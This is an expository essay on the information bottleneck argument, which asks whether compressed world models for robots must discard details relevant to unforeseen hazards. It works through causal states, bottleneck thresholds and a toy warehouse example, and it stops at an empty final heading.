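# Must a compressed world model discard details that later matter? The information bottleneck argument

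## What a world model compresses, and the argument in outline

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it. A delivery robot with such a model can predict what would happen if it turned or stopped before it does either. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds.

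Many current world models make their predictions from a compressed internal description rather than from raw camera images. Compression means treating some different situations as the same. The information bottleneck argument, which comes from information theory, is that such a model must lose some detail on which a later accident will depend. Parts of this argument are much stronger than others.

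*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the safety of these systems, gives a general form that fits most designs. The agent has a history h of past observations and actions. An encoder compresses that history into a latent state, z = e(h). A predictor takes the latent state and a candidate action and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state, often with a reward or a safety cost. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, has an encoder for camera images and a predictor that forecasts future latent states from actions, a design known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A planner can query the predictor for each candidate sequence of actions, or a learning algorithm can train a policy on trajectories generated by the predictor. In both cases, the components after the encoder normally receive the latent state, not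 the scene itself.

### Why designers compress

The most obvious reason to compress is to save computation. Planning requires running the predictor many times, and in the attention-based networks that most such models use, the computation per run grows with the square of the number of tokens (units of code) per image. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) report in *Planning in 8 Tokens* that a leading navigation model with 784 tokens per image needed up to three minutes of computation to plan one episode. They cut each image to eight 16-bit tokens and planned about 40 times faster at comparable accuracy. The eight tokens total 128 bits, while an uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million. The researchers write that the question is "not whether to lose information, but which information to preserve", and they hypothesise that the fine visual detail they drop is largely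 irrelevant to planning.

Designers also want a model that ignores irrelevant change. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the example of a self-driving car, which must track traffic lights but not the positions of leaves on nearby trees. Their method aims to merge two histories when, under every action, both lead to the same rewards and the same distribution over later groups of merged histories. On a standard set of control tasks with distracting video backgrounds, it earned the highest average return of the methods they compared.

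A small latent state alone does not bring this benefit. *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel remains very susceptible to task-irrelevant visual distractors. *StarWM* (2026) describes a related failure in DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns by reconstructing its input images. When an object's position was fixed, a probe (a small classifier trained to read one property off the latent state) identified the object's shape every time. When the position varied at random, accuracy at the 15-step horizon fell to 67.6%, because the model used its limited capacity to encode position, which was irrelevant to the objective.

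The third reason is generalisation. A predictor that never receives the colour of the walls cannot learn a false rule that depends on it. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, adds that a learning algorithm should need less data when the representation contains only relevant content, because the algorithm doesn't have to find out what is relevant.

### A warehouse with five bits

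A toy example lets us count what compression removes. Each observation a warehouse robot makes has four independent parts, with all values equally likely.

| Part of the observation | Possible values | Bits | At the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | one of four aisles | 2 | stays put |
| Floor patch | matt or shiny | 1 | stays put |
| Door sign | open or closed | 1 | unchanged with probability 0.9 |
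| Lamp | on or off | 1 | takes a fresh random value |

Entropy, written H(X), measures the uncertainty about X in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values, where p is the probability of each. The warehouse has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 equally likely observations, so H(X) = log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, so that I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The door sign's next state has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing its present state leaves 0.47 bits, because the sign flips one time in ten, so the two states share about 0.53 bits. The lamp's present and next states share no information.

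The remaining definitions follow Achille and Soatto (2018), *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. A latent state Z is sufficient for a target Y if it keeps all the information the observation X contains about Y, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). If the target is the obstacle's aisle at the next step, a latent state that records only the present aisle is sufficient and uses 2 bits. One that records both the aisle and the lamp is also sufficient but uses 3 bits. The 2-bit state is the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed description that is still sufficient for the target.

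Invariance means giving the same latent state to observations that differ in some respect. The aisle-only state divides the 32 observations into four groups of eight, and within each group the floor, sign and lamp can take any value without changing the latent state.

Achille and Soatto prove a link between sufficiency and invariance. They define a nuisance as any variable that affects the observation but is independent of the target, and show that a sufficient state can carry at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. For the state with aisle and lamp, that limit is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the lamp uses all of it. For the aisle-only state, the limit is zero. Compressing a sufficient state to its minimum therefore removes every nuisance at once, without the designer having to list them. This is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also causes problems because a nuisance, under this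 definition, need not be harmless. The shiny floor counts as a nuisance too.

By the data processing inequality, computation cannot create information. If Z depends on the world only through the observation X, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for every Y. Suppose the robot skids exactly when the floor is shiny. The observation carries 1 bit about skidding, but the aisle-only state carries none. No network, however large, can compute anything from that state that carries information about skidding, so a skid detector attached to it would do no better than a coin toss.

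### The argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A useful latent state merges some observations.
2. A training target fixes which observations it merges.
3. Hazards that nobody knew in advance need not respect that target.
4. So some hazard may turn on a difference that the latent state has merged away.
5. Nothing that reads only the latent state can then recover that difference.

The first premise is a claim about engineering. If there are fewer codes than observations, some observations must share a code, but sufficiency doesn't require so few codes. Freed and colleagues point out that an encoder that preserved the entire history would also pass their test of sufficiency. The pressure to discard details in their system comes from adding a fixed amount of noise to a latent vector of fixed length, which limits how many situations the vector can distinguish. A designer willing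 to use a larger latent state can keep any particular detail, so "useful" in the premise mostly means small enough to be practical.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes each kind of sufficiency as a "compression target", which specifies what the latent state must keep and, by implication, what it should drop. Models trained to reconstruct every pixel are at one end of Kim's spectrum. Models such as MuZero, a game-playing system that keeps only what bears on rewards and the value of moves, are towards the other. The target mathematically determines what a perfectly minimal sufficient state merges. Real networks only approximate that ideal, and their architecture and training noise also affect what they drop. The second premise is therefore an empirical claim when applied to trained models, and a somewhat idealised one.

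The argument depends most on its third premise, which is a claim about the world. Behind it is a distinction Wang and colleagues make between a state that is enough for the task and one that is enough for safety. They observe that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose between safe actions. Suppose the warehouse robot earns its reward for getting through an open door without hitting the obstacle. At walking pace it needs only the aisle and the sign, which take 3 bits, and the floor makes no difference to any reward in the training data. Then the owner fits a heavier load and raises the speed limit. Two situations that differ only in the floor, and were interchangeable for the task, now have different stopping distances.

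A designer who had thought of skidding could have added a safety cost for it to the training target, which would have rewarded the encoder for keeping information about the floor. The argument therefore concerns unforeseen hazards, meaning harmful outcomes whose warning signs the encoder was not trained to keep. There is good reason to expect some, since the Shanghai team notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed body of training data. There is less direct evidence for the argument as a whole. Wang and colleagues gather studies in which visual distractions take up a model's capacity and hurt its performance at the task, which supports the idea that training objectives and the needs of control can diverge. They caution that these studies do not show which parts of a latent state represent a physical danger once a system works outside controlled settings.

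The fourth premise is safe as long as it is worded with "may", because for any two merged observations, one can define an outcome that is harmful after one and harmless after the other. Dittadi makes the same point about tasks: a representation that is sufficient for every training task, and as small as possible, might still be insufficient for a new one. The thesis recommends keeping whatever any reasonably expected task could need, which is sensible but cannot cover hazards that nobody expects. The mathematics does not determine whether the world contains a harmful outcome that depends on the difference between two given merged observations, or how often it would occur. Anyone who concludes that a compressed model *must* miss a real hazard is therefore adding an assumption.

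The remaining claim, that the lost difference cannot be recovered, is the data processing inequality. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove a version for systems that change over time. They construct a case in which a safe trajectory and an unsafe one produce identical latent states and control inputs at every moment, so no monitor that reads only those signals can tell them apart.

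The result doesn't apply to a monitor that can also see the raw observations. It also may not apply to a monitor that follows the latent state over time. Mootz and colleagues note that if the dropped variable affects a kept one, an observer can work out the dropped variable from how the kept one changes. The latent state can also retain some information about a dropped variable that is correlated with a kept one. In the warehouse example, all information about the floor is lost because the parts of the warehouse are independent by design. In a real building, floors are often shiny because something has spilled, so a latent state that keeps the spill also keeps some information about the shine.

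### Three ways to lose a detail

When a robot skids on a floor that its world model treated as safe, the fault may lie in the sensor, the encoder or the predictor. The information bottleneck argument concerns only the encoder, but it is easy to mistake accidents caused by the sensor or predictor for evidence of it.

If the robot's camera cannot tell a matt floor from a shiny one, that detail was never in the observation and no encoder could have kept it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a clear example, in which a robot arm had to keep a pan of wax from overheating, though an ordinary colour camera does not record temperature. Colour images removed an estimated 22% or so of the uncertainty about overheating, and infrared images about 80%. These estimates come from probes on encoded images, so on their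 own they cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to the camera rather than the encoder. The colour camera's inability to record temperature is the better reason to attribute the shortfall to the camera here.

An encoder loss looks different on paper. The observation still carries its 1 bit about the floor, and the latent state carries none.

In the remaining case, the latent state carries the floor bit, but the predictor forecasts the same stopping distance on both surfaces. Wang and colleagues describe models that predict coherent futures but rank the candidate actions in the wrong order. Because the latent state still contains the information, engineers could recover the warning by retraining the predictor or attaching a probe to the latent state, without changing the encoder.

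The survey divides these failures a little differently, with separate stages for observations, the internal state and predicted dynamics. It assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. But it discusses an accurate observation that reveals too little under the same stage as an encoder that compresses too much, because in both cases the internal state confuses two different situations. To decide whether compression is to blame, we have to separate these two cases. A larger latent state, trained on a better target, could let the warehouse robot represent the shiny floor, but it would not let a colour camera measure the temperature of wax.

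## Compression that loses nothing about the future

The warehouse lamp takes a new random value at every step. A latent state that leaves out the lamp merges the 32 possible observations into 16 pairs, yet it predicts the next observation exactly as well as the full observation. So a latent state can merge observations, as the argument's first premise says, without losing any information about the future.

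The general rule for harmless merging comes from statistics. A statistic is any function of the observation, so every deterministic encoder computes one. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2017) shows how to construct the smallest statistic that is still sufficient for a target Y. Two observations go in the same group exactly when every value of Y has the same probability given either one. The group label is the minimal sufficient statistic, which is unique apart from the choice of labels.

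Suppose the target is the robot's whole next observation. Two observations that differ only in the lamp have matching lists, because the next lamp value is a coin toss either way. A difference in the door sign changes the list, because an open sign will still be open with probability 0.9, while a closed one will be open with probability 0.1. A difference in the aisle or the floor also changes the list, because both stay the same from one observation to the next. The recipe therefore gives 16 groups, and naming one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This state keeps the floor, which the aisle-only state dropped, because the target now includes everything the robot will observe next.

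### Causal states

A robot usually has a history of observations and may need to predict many steps ahead. Causal states come from applying the same method with the entire past as X and the entire future as Y. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes how to build this grouping in steps. The method first groups pasts that give the same prediction for the next observation. It then splits any group whose members give different predictions for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on without limit. Freed and colleagues use a similar rule to merge a car's histories, but they compare future rewards rather than future observations.

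Causal states are sufficient for predicting the future. By the data processing inequality, no summary of the past can predict better than the past itself. A causal state predicts equally well because all the pasts in it share one forecast, so knowing the state gives the same forecast as knowing the exact past. Therefore I(state; future) = I(past; future).

To prove that the causal states are also minimal, suppose that a rival encoder predicts equally well, but one of its codes covers pasts from two different causal states. The forecast for that code is a mixture of two different forecasts, and mixing different forecasts always raises the average uncertainty. For example, an open sign leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next sign, and so does a closed one. An encoder that merged the two would give even odds, which leave 1 bit of uncertainty. The rival would therefore predict worse than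 the causal states, which contradicts the assumption. So each of its codes must lie inside a single causal state, and one can compute the causal state from the code. Since a function of the code cannot have higher entropy than the code itself, the rival stores at least as many bits as the causal states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that any equally small rival must group pasts in the same way, except possibly those of probability zero. Informally, causal states keep all and only the distinctions between pasts that affect the forecast.

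This is a serious objection to the information bottleneck argument, because the guarantee covers even hazards that nobody has thought of. If a collision or a fire would show up anywhere in the robot's later observations, the causal state gives it the same probability as the full history does. The guarantee doesn't cover an outcome that depends on the lamp's present state but leaves no trace in any later observation.

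Compression that loses nothing about the future can still lose the causes of past events. Two pasts that give the same predictions about the future share a causal state even if their causes differ, so an investigator may not be able to tell from the state why something went wrong. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) finds a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability in world models used to test AI agents. It gives one procedure for minimising memory and another for tracking the causes of undesirable outcomes, and shows that no single model is best by every criterion.

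### Bits stored and bits carried

The statistical complexity of a process, C, is the entropy of its causal states, which is the average number of bits about the past that the smallest perfect predictor has to store. The predictive information, E, also called excess entropy, is the mutual information between past and future.

C is never smaller than E. Because causal states are sufficient, E equals I(state; future), which cannot exceed the state's entropy, C. C and E are equal only if the causal state can always be determined from the future. Otherwise the predictor has to store some distinctions that might affect what happens next but often turn out not to.

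Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give a simple example. A process produces a string of 0s and 1s. A 0 is always followed by a 1, and after a 1 a fair coin toss decides. Only the last symbol affects what comes next, so an endless past reduces to two causal states, "last symbol 0" and "last symbol 1". Since a 0 can appear only after a 1, and does so half the time, there are half as many 0s as 1s. The states therefore have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and

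C = ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.918 bits.

We can find E by comparing the uncertainty about the next symbol with and without knowing the state. Without the state, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/3, which again gives 0.918 bits. With the state, the uncertainty is 1 bit after a 1 and zero after a 0, or 0.667 bits on average. Knowing the state therefore removes about 0.252 bits of uncertainty. Later symbols add nothing to E, because once the next symbol is known, the present one doesn't affect them.

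So a perfect predictor stores 0.918 bits to carry 0.252 bits of information about the future. If the next symbol is a 0, the state must have been "last symbol 1". If it is a 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, the two states were equally likely, and no later symbol reveals which it was. This one bit of uncertainty, present two-thirds of the time, makes up the gap of two-thirds of a bit. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) calls this gap the crypticity of the process.

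Because of this gap, an engineer who sized the latent state to match an estimate of the environment's predictive information, E, would make it too small. Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against treating E as the amount of memory required, since it is only a lower bound.

In the warehouse, the gap is smaller.

| Part of the observation | Bits observed | Bits stored | Bits carried to the future |
|---|---|---|---|
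| Obstacle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Floor patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door sign | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3.53 |

A latent state that omits the lamp stores 4 bits and keeps all 3.53 bits of predictive information. The 0.47-bit difference comes entirely from the sign, which takes a full bit to store but sometimes flips.

Harmless compression can be enormous in physical systems. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, estimate that specifying the exact microscopic state of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. For someone who observes only the gas's total internal energy, once a millisecond, the statistical complexity is 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 carry over to the future.

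### What the guarantee assumes

Those 33.3 bits lose no information about future energy readings, but they contain almost none about where any atom is. Causal states depend on which sensors one uses and how often one reads them. Shalizi and Moore note that a variable can behave like a series of coin tosses at long intervals and still be highly predictable at short ones. If the warehouse lamp held each value for half a second, a robot that looked once a second would record pure noise, while one that looked ten times a second could predict most of its readings.

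Which details can be discarded also depends on how the robot acts. Suppose a wheel squeaks once when a bolt comes loose. The loose bolt makes no difference at walking pace, but at double that speed the wheel comes off. If the robot only drives at walking pace, pasts with and without the squeak have the same future, so they share a causal state. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to systems with inputs, where two pasts share a state only if they give the same output probabilities for every sequence of future inputs. Under this definition the squeak is kept, but applying it requires the designer to know what happens at speeds the robot has never driven.

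That knowledge is a large assumption even without a change of speed. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs assume that the exact probabilities of sequences of every length are known. Causal states can also be estimated from data, and Shalizi and Moore report that methods for doing this converge on the right answer given enough data and mild statistical assumptions. With limited data, however, a lamp that matters once in a million steps looks the same as one that never matters.

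The proofs also concern futures of every length, but a designer may train a model to predict only a few steps. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) note in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* that the smallest state that perfectly predicts a limited number of steps can be smaller than the causal state. A model trained on the next 15 steps could therefore discard a warning whose effects first appear at step 20, without incurring any penalty in training.

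Whether trained networks come close to causal states is an empirical question. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on the board game Othello and on a toy world of two discs moving at constant velocity. They then overwrote the networks' internal states and checked whether the predictions changed as the real game or world would. Their results suggest that the Othello network compresses the history of moves into a board position partway through its computation. The disc network seems to shift its recent frames forward and refine them into a picture of the next one, apparently without reducing its history to positions and velocities, which would be enough to predict the future.

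This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that training for prediction doesn't always push a network to the smallest sufficient state. A real network might therefore retain information about the lamp by accident. Relying on this would be unwise, because that information doesn't help the network predict, so training does nothing to preserve it.

### When the process changes

For unforeseen hazards, the most important assumption is that the process stays the same. Suppose the warehouse owner rewires the lamp so that it lights up one step before a forklift starts. The lamp looks the same as before, on half the time and in no predictable order. But the observation now carries 1 bit about whether a forklift is about to start, and the 4-bit latent state carries none of it. Perfect prediction now requires 5 bits of storage. Retraining the predictor can't help, because the encoder, which was perfect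 for the old process, still discards the lamp's state.

A new process may require different states rather than more storage. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, consider an agent that uses a model of the binary process above to interpret a different one, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s, the next symbol must be another 1, and otherwise a fair coin toss decides. The new process also has two causal states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so it has the same statistical complexity of 0.918 bits. But its states record whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, while the old states record only the last symbol. All 0.918 bits stored in the new process's states are information about its future, and the last symbol alone provides only 0.252 of them.

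Shalizi and Moore extend the theory to processes whose statistics change over time, as long as each past still gives the same probabilities for what follows. For example, if obstacles began to appear in the first aisle nine times out of ten, the 4-bit state would remain sufficient, because an obstacle there would still behave as before.

The exception for pasts of probability zero matters when something happens for the first time. Such pasts don't affect any average, so a perfect minimal model may group them in any way. If the original process never included smoke, an encoder that gives a smoky aisle the same code as an empty one satisfies the theorem as well as an encoder that separates them, although the difference matters once smoke appears.

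### The missing premise

Loss is unavoidable under two conditions. The first is that the latent state stores fewer bits than the statistical complexity. By the minimality proof, such a state must merge some pasts that have different futures. A 3-bit state in the warehouse has to lose something about the obstacle, the floor or the sign, though the theorem doesn't determine which. Designers may choose to accept this loss. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, observe that causal states preserve all predictive information, even when losing a little would save a lot of storage, whereas the information bottleneck method generally discards some.

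The other condition is that the future comes to depend on a distinction the latent state has already discarded. Spare capacity helps only if the encoder happened to use it to preserve that distinction.

To justify the word "must", the argument therefore needs the further premise that either real latent states are too small for their environments or those environments will change in a way that makes a discarded detail matter. The first is easy to believe of very compact models. The eight-token planner, for example, allows 128 bits per image. If an image shows 129 warehouse shelves, each equally likely to be full or empty, independent of the others and slow to change, recording which ones are full takes 129 bits.

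## Which details go first when the model has too little room

Unlike the theory of causal states, the information bottleneck determines what a 3-bit latent state in the warehouse should lose, at least for an ideal encoder. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed the bottleneck in *The information bottleneck method* as a way to compress data while keeping what matters for a chosen purpose.

Claude Shannon's older rate–distortion theory already covered lossy compression. It requires the user to supply a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to replace each input with each code. Tishby and colleagues objected that the right function is rarely available. For example, nobody can list which components of a speech sound a listener relies on. They instead name a second variable, such as the transcript of the speech, and count as loss only the information about that variable that the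 code omits.

Let X be the observation, Z the latent state and Y the target. The best encoder is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the latent state keeps about the observation, which acts as a cost. The second contains the number of bits it keeps about the target, and β sets how much each of those is worth. At β = 2, storing a bit pays off if it brings more than half a bit about the target. At β = 0, the best encoder gives every observation the same code. As β grows without limit, the best encoder keeps every detail that helps to predict the target. (Some papers put the weight on the other term, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

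A stored bit can provide at most one bit of information about the target, by the data processing inequality. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) note in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* that storing anything is therefore pointless when β is below 1.

The encoder may also be random, which lets the method keep part of a detail. For example, it could record the door sign but get it wrong one time in twenty, which takes 0.71 bits instead of 1.

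### Finding the best encoder

Tishby and colleagues show that the best encoder satisfies three equations. The first gives the probability of assigning observation x to code z:

p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−β D(x,z)) / N(x)

Here D(x,z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the forecast for the observation and the forecast for the code. It measures the extra surprise, on average, of someone who uses the code's forecast when the observation's own forecast is the right one. N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other two equations define the frequency of each code and its forecast:

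p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

The assignments and the codes' forecasts depend on each other, so the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation.

1. Choose β and some initial assignment of observations to codes.
2. Work out how often each code occurs, and average the forecasts of its observations to get its own forecast.
3. Reassign every observation, favouring codes that are common and whose forecasts are close to the observation's own.
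4. Return to step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

Tishby and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, though not always to the same solution. Strouse and Schwab (2016) add in *The deterministic information bottleneck* that a code with no observations never regains any, so the number of codes in use can fall during a run but not rise.

In the warehouse, two observations that differ only in the lamp have the same forecast, so the algorithm treats them identically. If the code merges open and closed signs, it gives even odds for the next sign, and D is 0.53 bits. If it merges two aisles, it gives even odds between them when the truth is certain, and D is 1 bit. Merging two signs therefore loses less predictive information than merging two aisles.

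Running the algorithm for many values of β traces a curve showing the most information about the target that an encoder can carry for each amount of information it stores. An encoder below the curve could carry more about the target without storing more. The slope at any point is 1/β. The curve can only get flatter as the encoder stores more, because the details that give the most information about the target per bit are stored first.

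### The same method applied to prediction

For a world model, the natural choice is to make X the past and Y the future. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proves that, as β grows without limit, this version recovers the causal states, which are groups of pasts with identical forecasts.

Their proof first shows that as β rises, the factor 2^(−βD) shrinks so fast that each past is assigned with certainty to the code with the nearest forecast. With enough codes, that forecast is the past's own, so the encoder loses no information about the future. Many encoders achieve this, including one that memorises the whole past. The second part of the proof shows that the causal states do it with the fewest bits, so the penalty on storage selects them, however small its relative weight. Still and colleagues point out that without this penalty all these encoders would score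 equally well, so an objective that rewards only prediction would not single out the causal states.

At lower values of β, the method gives the best smaller models. In *Structure or Noise?*, Still and Crutchfield (2007) traced the curve for a process with infinitely many causal states. They used pasts of five symbols and futures of two, and at those lengths six states are enough to predict perfectly.

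| States in the model | Bits stored | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the three-state model, two states match the two most distinctive forecasts. The third combines the remaining pasts, whose forecasts are more alike. So when the model has too little room, the method first merges the pasts whose forecasts differ least.

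Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) write in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* that the statistical complexity is infinite for many processes, perhaps most. No finite latent state could predict such a process perfectly, which would supply the missing premise that real latent states are too small. However, "most" refers to a class of mathematical processes, not to warehouses or roads. The table also suggests that an unavoidable loss can be tiny, since four states were nearly enough for short strings from a process with infinitely many states.

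### When each detail becomes worth keeping

Chechik and colleagues solved the problem exactly for Gaussian variables, which follow bell curves. In this case, the observation splits into independent components, each with a correlation ρ to a matching component of the target. The best encoder leaves out a component until β exceeds 1/ρ². This threshold is 1.23 for a correlation of 0.9, 4 for 0.5, and 100 for 0.1. In one of their examples, the observation explains only 5% of the target's variance, so the threshold is 20 and the best encoder keeps nothing at β = 15.

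Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, explain these thresholds geometrically. They can also be explained by the return on storage, meaning the information gained about the target per bit stored. A component's return starts at ρ² and falls as the encoder records the component more precisely. All the storage therefore goes to the best component until its return has fallen to the next one's initial return. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the stronger component takes the first 1.84 bits before the weaker one gets any.

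This order doesn't seem to depend much on the details of the method. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, replaced mutual information with two other families of measures and found the same critical values of β. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) derives a similar rule for variables that are not Gaussian, in which a new component enters when the strongest correlation the encoder hasn't yet captured, which may be nonlinear, equals 1/√β.

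The same rule applies in the warehouse. The obstacle and the floor do not change, so each correlates perfectly with its next value. The sign's correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which squares to 0.64.

| Part of the observation | Squared correlation with its next value | Worth keeping above β = |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1 | 1 |
| Floor patch | 1 | 1 |
| Door sign | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Lamp | 0 | never |

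The sign enters the code gradually. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives the exact solution for a pair of two-valued variables like the current sign and the next one. The best code is a copy of the current sign with errors at a rate q that falls as β rises. At β = 2, the formulas give an error rate of about 5%, and the copy stores 0.70 bits and carries 0.41 of the 0.53 bits available about the next sign.

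An encoder with exactly 3 bits of room predicts best if it drops the sign. Keeping the aisle and the floor gives it 3 bits of information about the next observation, while keeping the sign instead of the floor gives it only 2.53. The sign is dropped because it is less predictable than the floor, regardless of its importance. People and vehicles change course more often than shelves do, so a bit used to encode a person's position may improve prediction less than a bit used to encode a shelf.

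With less than 3 bits, the method no longer gives a single answer. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, examine targets that the observation determines completely, as the obstacle and floor are here. The curve is then a straight line on which each stored bit gives one bit about the target. With 2 bits, an encoder could keep the aisle and drop the floor, keep the floor and record only which half of the warehouse the obstacle is in, or report both in full two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. All three encoders are optimal, so the theory does not determine whether the robot will hit obstacles or skid.

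### A warning sign seen once in a million observations

A bottleneck does not force an ideal encoder to drop rare details, even though they contribute little information.

Suppose a wisp of smoke appears in one warehouse observation in a million, independently of everything else, and a fire starts at the next step if and only if there is smoke. The entropy of the smoke is about 0.00002 bits. Because the smoke determines whether there will be a fire, it also carries about 0.00002 bits about the next observation. Each bit stored about the smoke therefore provides one bit about the next observation, the highest possible ratio, so the smoke becomes worth keeping at β = 1, along with the obstacle and the floor and before the sign.

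The assignment formula gives the same answer for a choice between an ordinary code, which forecasts a fire with probability one in a million, and a special code for smoke. For a smoky observation, D is zero with the special code and log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, with the ordinary one. At β = 1, the ordinary code's factor of 2^(−19.9), or one in a million, exactly offsets its being a million times more common. At β = 2, the observation is a million times more likely to be assigned to the special code.

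An encoder needs a much higher β to keep an unreliable warning. If a fire follows smoke only one time in ten, the squared correlation is about 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 10. An ideal encoder at β = 5 would ignore the smoke entirely, even though a warehouse owner would want a robot to react to a one-in-ten chance of fire.

Even a perfectly reliable warning is hard for a model to keep in practice. Ignoring the smoke adds 19.9 bits of surprise on the day of the fire, but only 0.00002 bits per observation on average, out of more than 3.5 bits of predictive information. Several ordinary imperfections can outweigh such a small average loss.

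- A training set of a million observations has a 37% chance of containing no smoke at all.
- Networks usually learn from small batches of data. With 1,000 observations in each, 999 batches in every thousand would contain no smoke, and nothing in them would discourage the network from reusing the smoke code for something else.
- An algorithm that reaches only a local optimum may settle on an encoder without a smoke code. In the iterative algorithm above, a code that falls out of use never returns.

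Estimation error is a further difficulty. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) cites a bound on the error in estimating mutual information from n samples, which is proportional to the number of possible observations times log n/√n. If we ignore the unknown constant, the bound for a yes-or-no variable and a million samples is about 0.03, over a thousand times the amount at stake. This is a worst case, and the real error could be far smaller. But Still and colleagues found that a method working from limited data needs a correction to avoid fitting random fluctuations, and a single sighting of smoke is hard to distinguish from a fluctuation.

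Kolchinsky and colleagues reach a related result in a different way. If the observation almost fully determines the target, with a departure of size ε, the best encoders shift by an amount of order −ε log ε. For ε of one in a million, this is again about 0.00002 bits. An engineer could not tell from the trade-off curve whether an encoder handles the exceptional cases.

### Squared error is harsher on small signals

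Many models learn by minimising squared error, the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. When the data's components are independent and Gaussian, rate–distortion theory has an exact rule for dividing bits among them under this measure, called reverse water-filling. Given an error level θ, a component with variance σ² above θ gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits, which brings its error down to θ. A component with variance below θ gets no bits, so the decoder always fills in its average value.

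Suppose the robot has three readings, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.01, and 3 bits of room. The level settles at θ = 0.25. The reading with the largest variance gets 2 bits, the middle one gets 1, and the smallest gets none. The smallest would get none even if it were a slight wobble that always precedes the loss of a wheel, because the rule doesn't depend on what a reading predicts.

The result also depends on the units. If the designer switches from metres to millimetres, the wobble's variance rises from 0.01 to 10,000 and the wobble takes all 3 bits. Mutual information doesn't change with the units, so the bottleneck would rank the wobble by how well it predicts the target.

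Squared error also limits the penalty for missing a rare event. If we code a fire as 1 and no fire as 0, a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1 on the day of the fire. That is only four times the 0.25 error it would make on each observation of the floor by always guessing halfway between matt and shiny. Over a million observations that include one fire, missing the fire adds 1/250,000 as much error as the floor does.

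### Bits measure surprise, not harm

Neither objective accounts for how bad an outcome is. A rare smudge on the wall that lasts exactly one more step would carry as many bits as the smoke, and an ideal encoder would give them equal priority. Tishby and colleagues observe that Shannon focused on transmitting information and left aside its value to the recipient. Their method adds relevance only through the choice of target. If the target is the whole next observation, all bits about it count equally.

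Giving extra weight to errors that lead to fires would mean writing a distortion function, which the bottleneck was meant to make unnecessary. Also, nobody can choose the weight for an unforeseen hazard. The order in which details are lost therefore gives some support to the information bottleneck argument. Encoders with too little room tend to lose details that predict the future unreliably and, in practice, rare details too, and some warnings of accidents are both rare and unreliable. But it doesn't follow that encoders are more likely to lose dangerous details than harmless ones with the same statistics.

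### Whether trained networks compress this way

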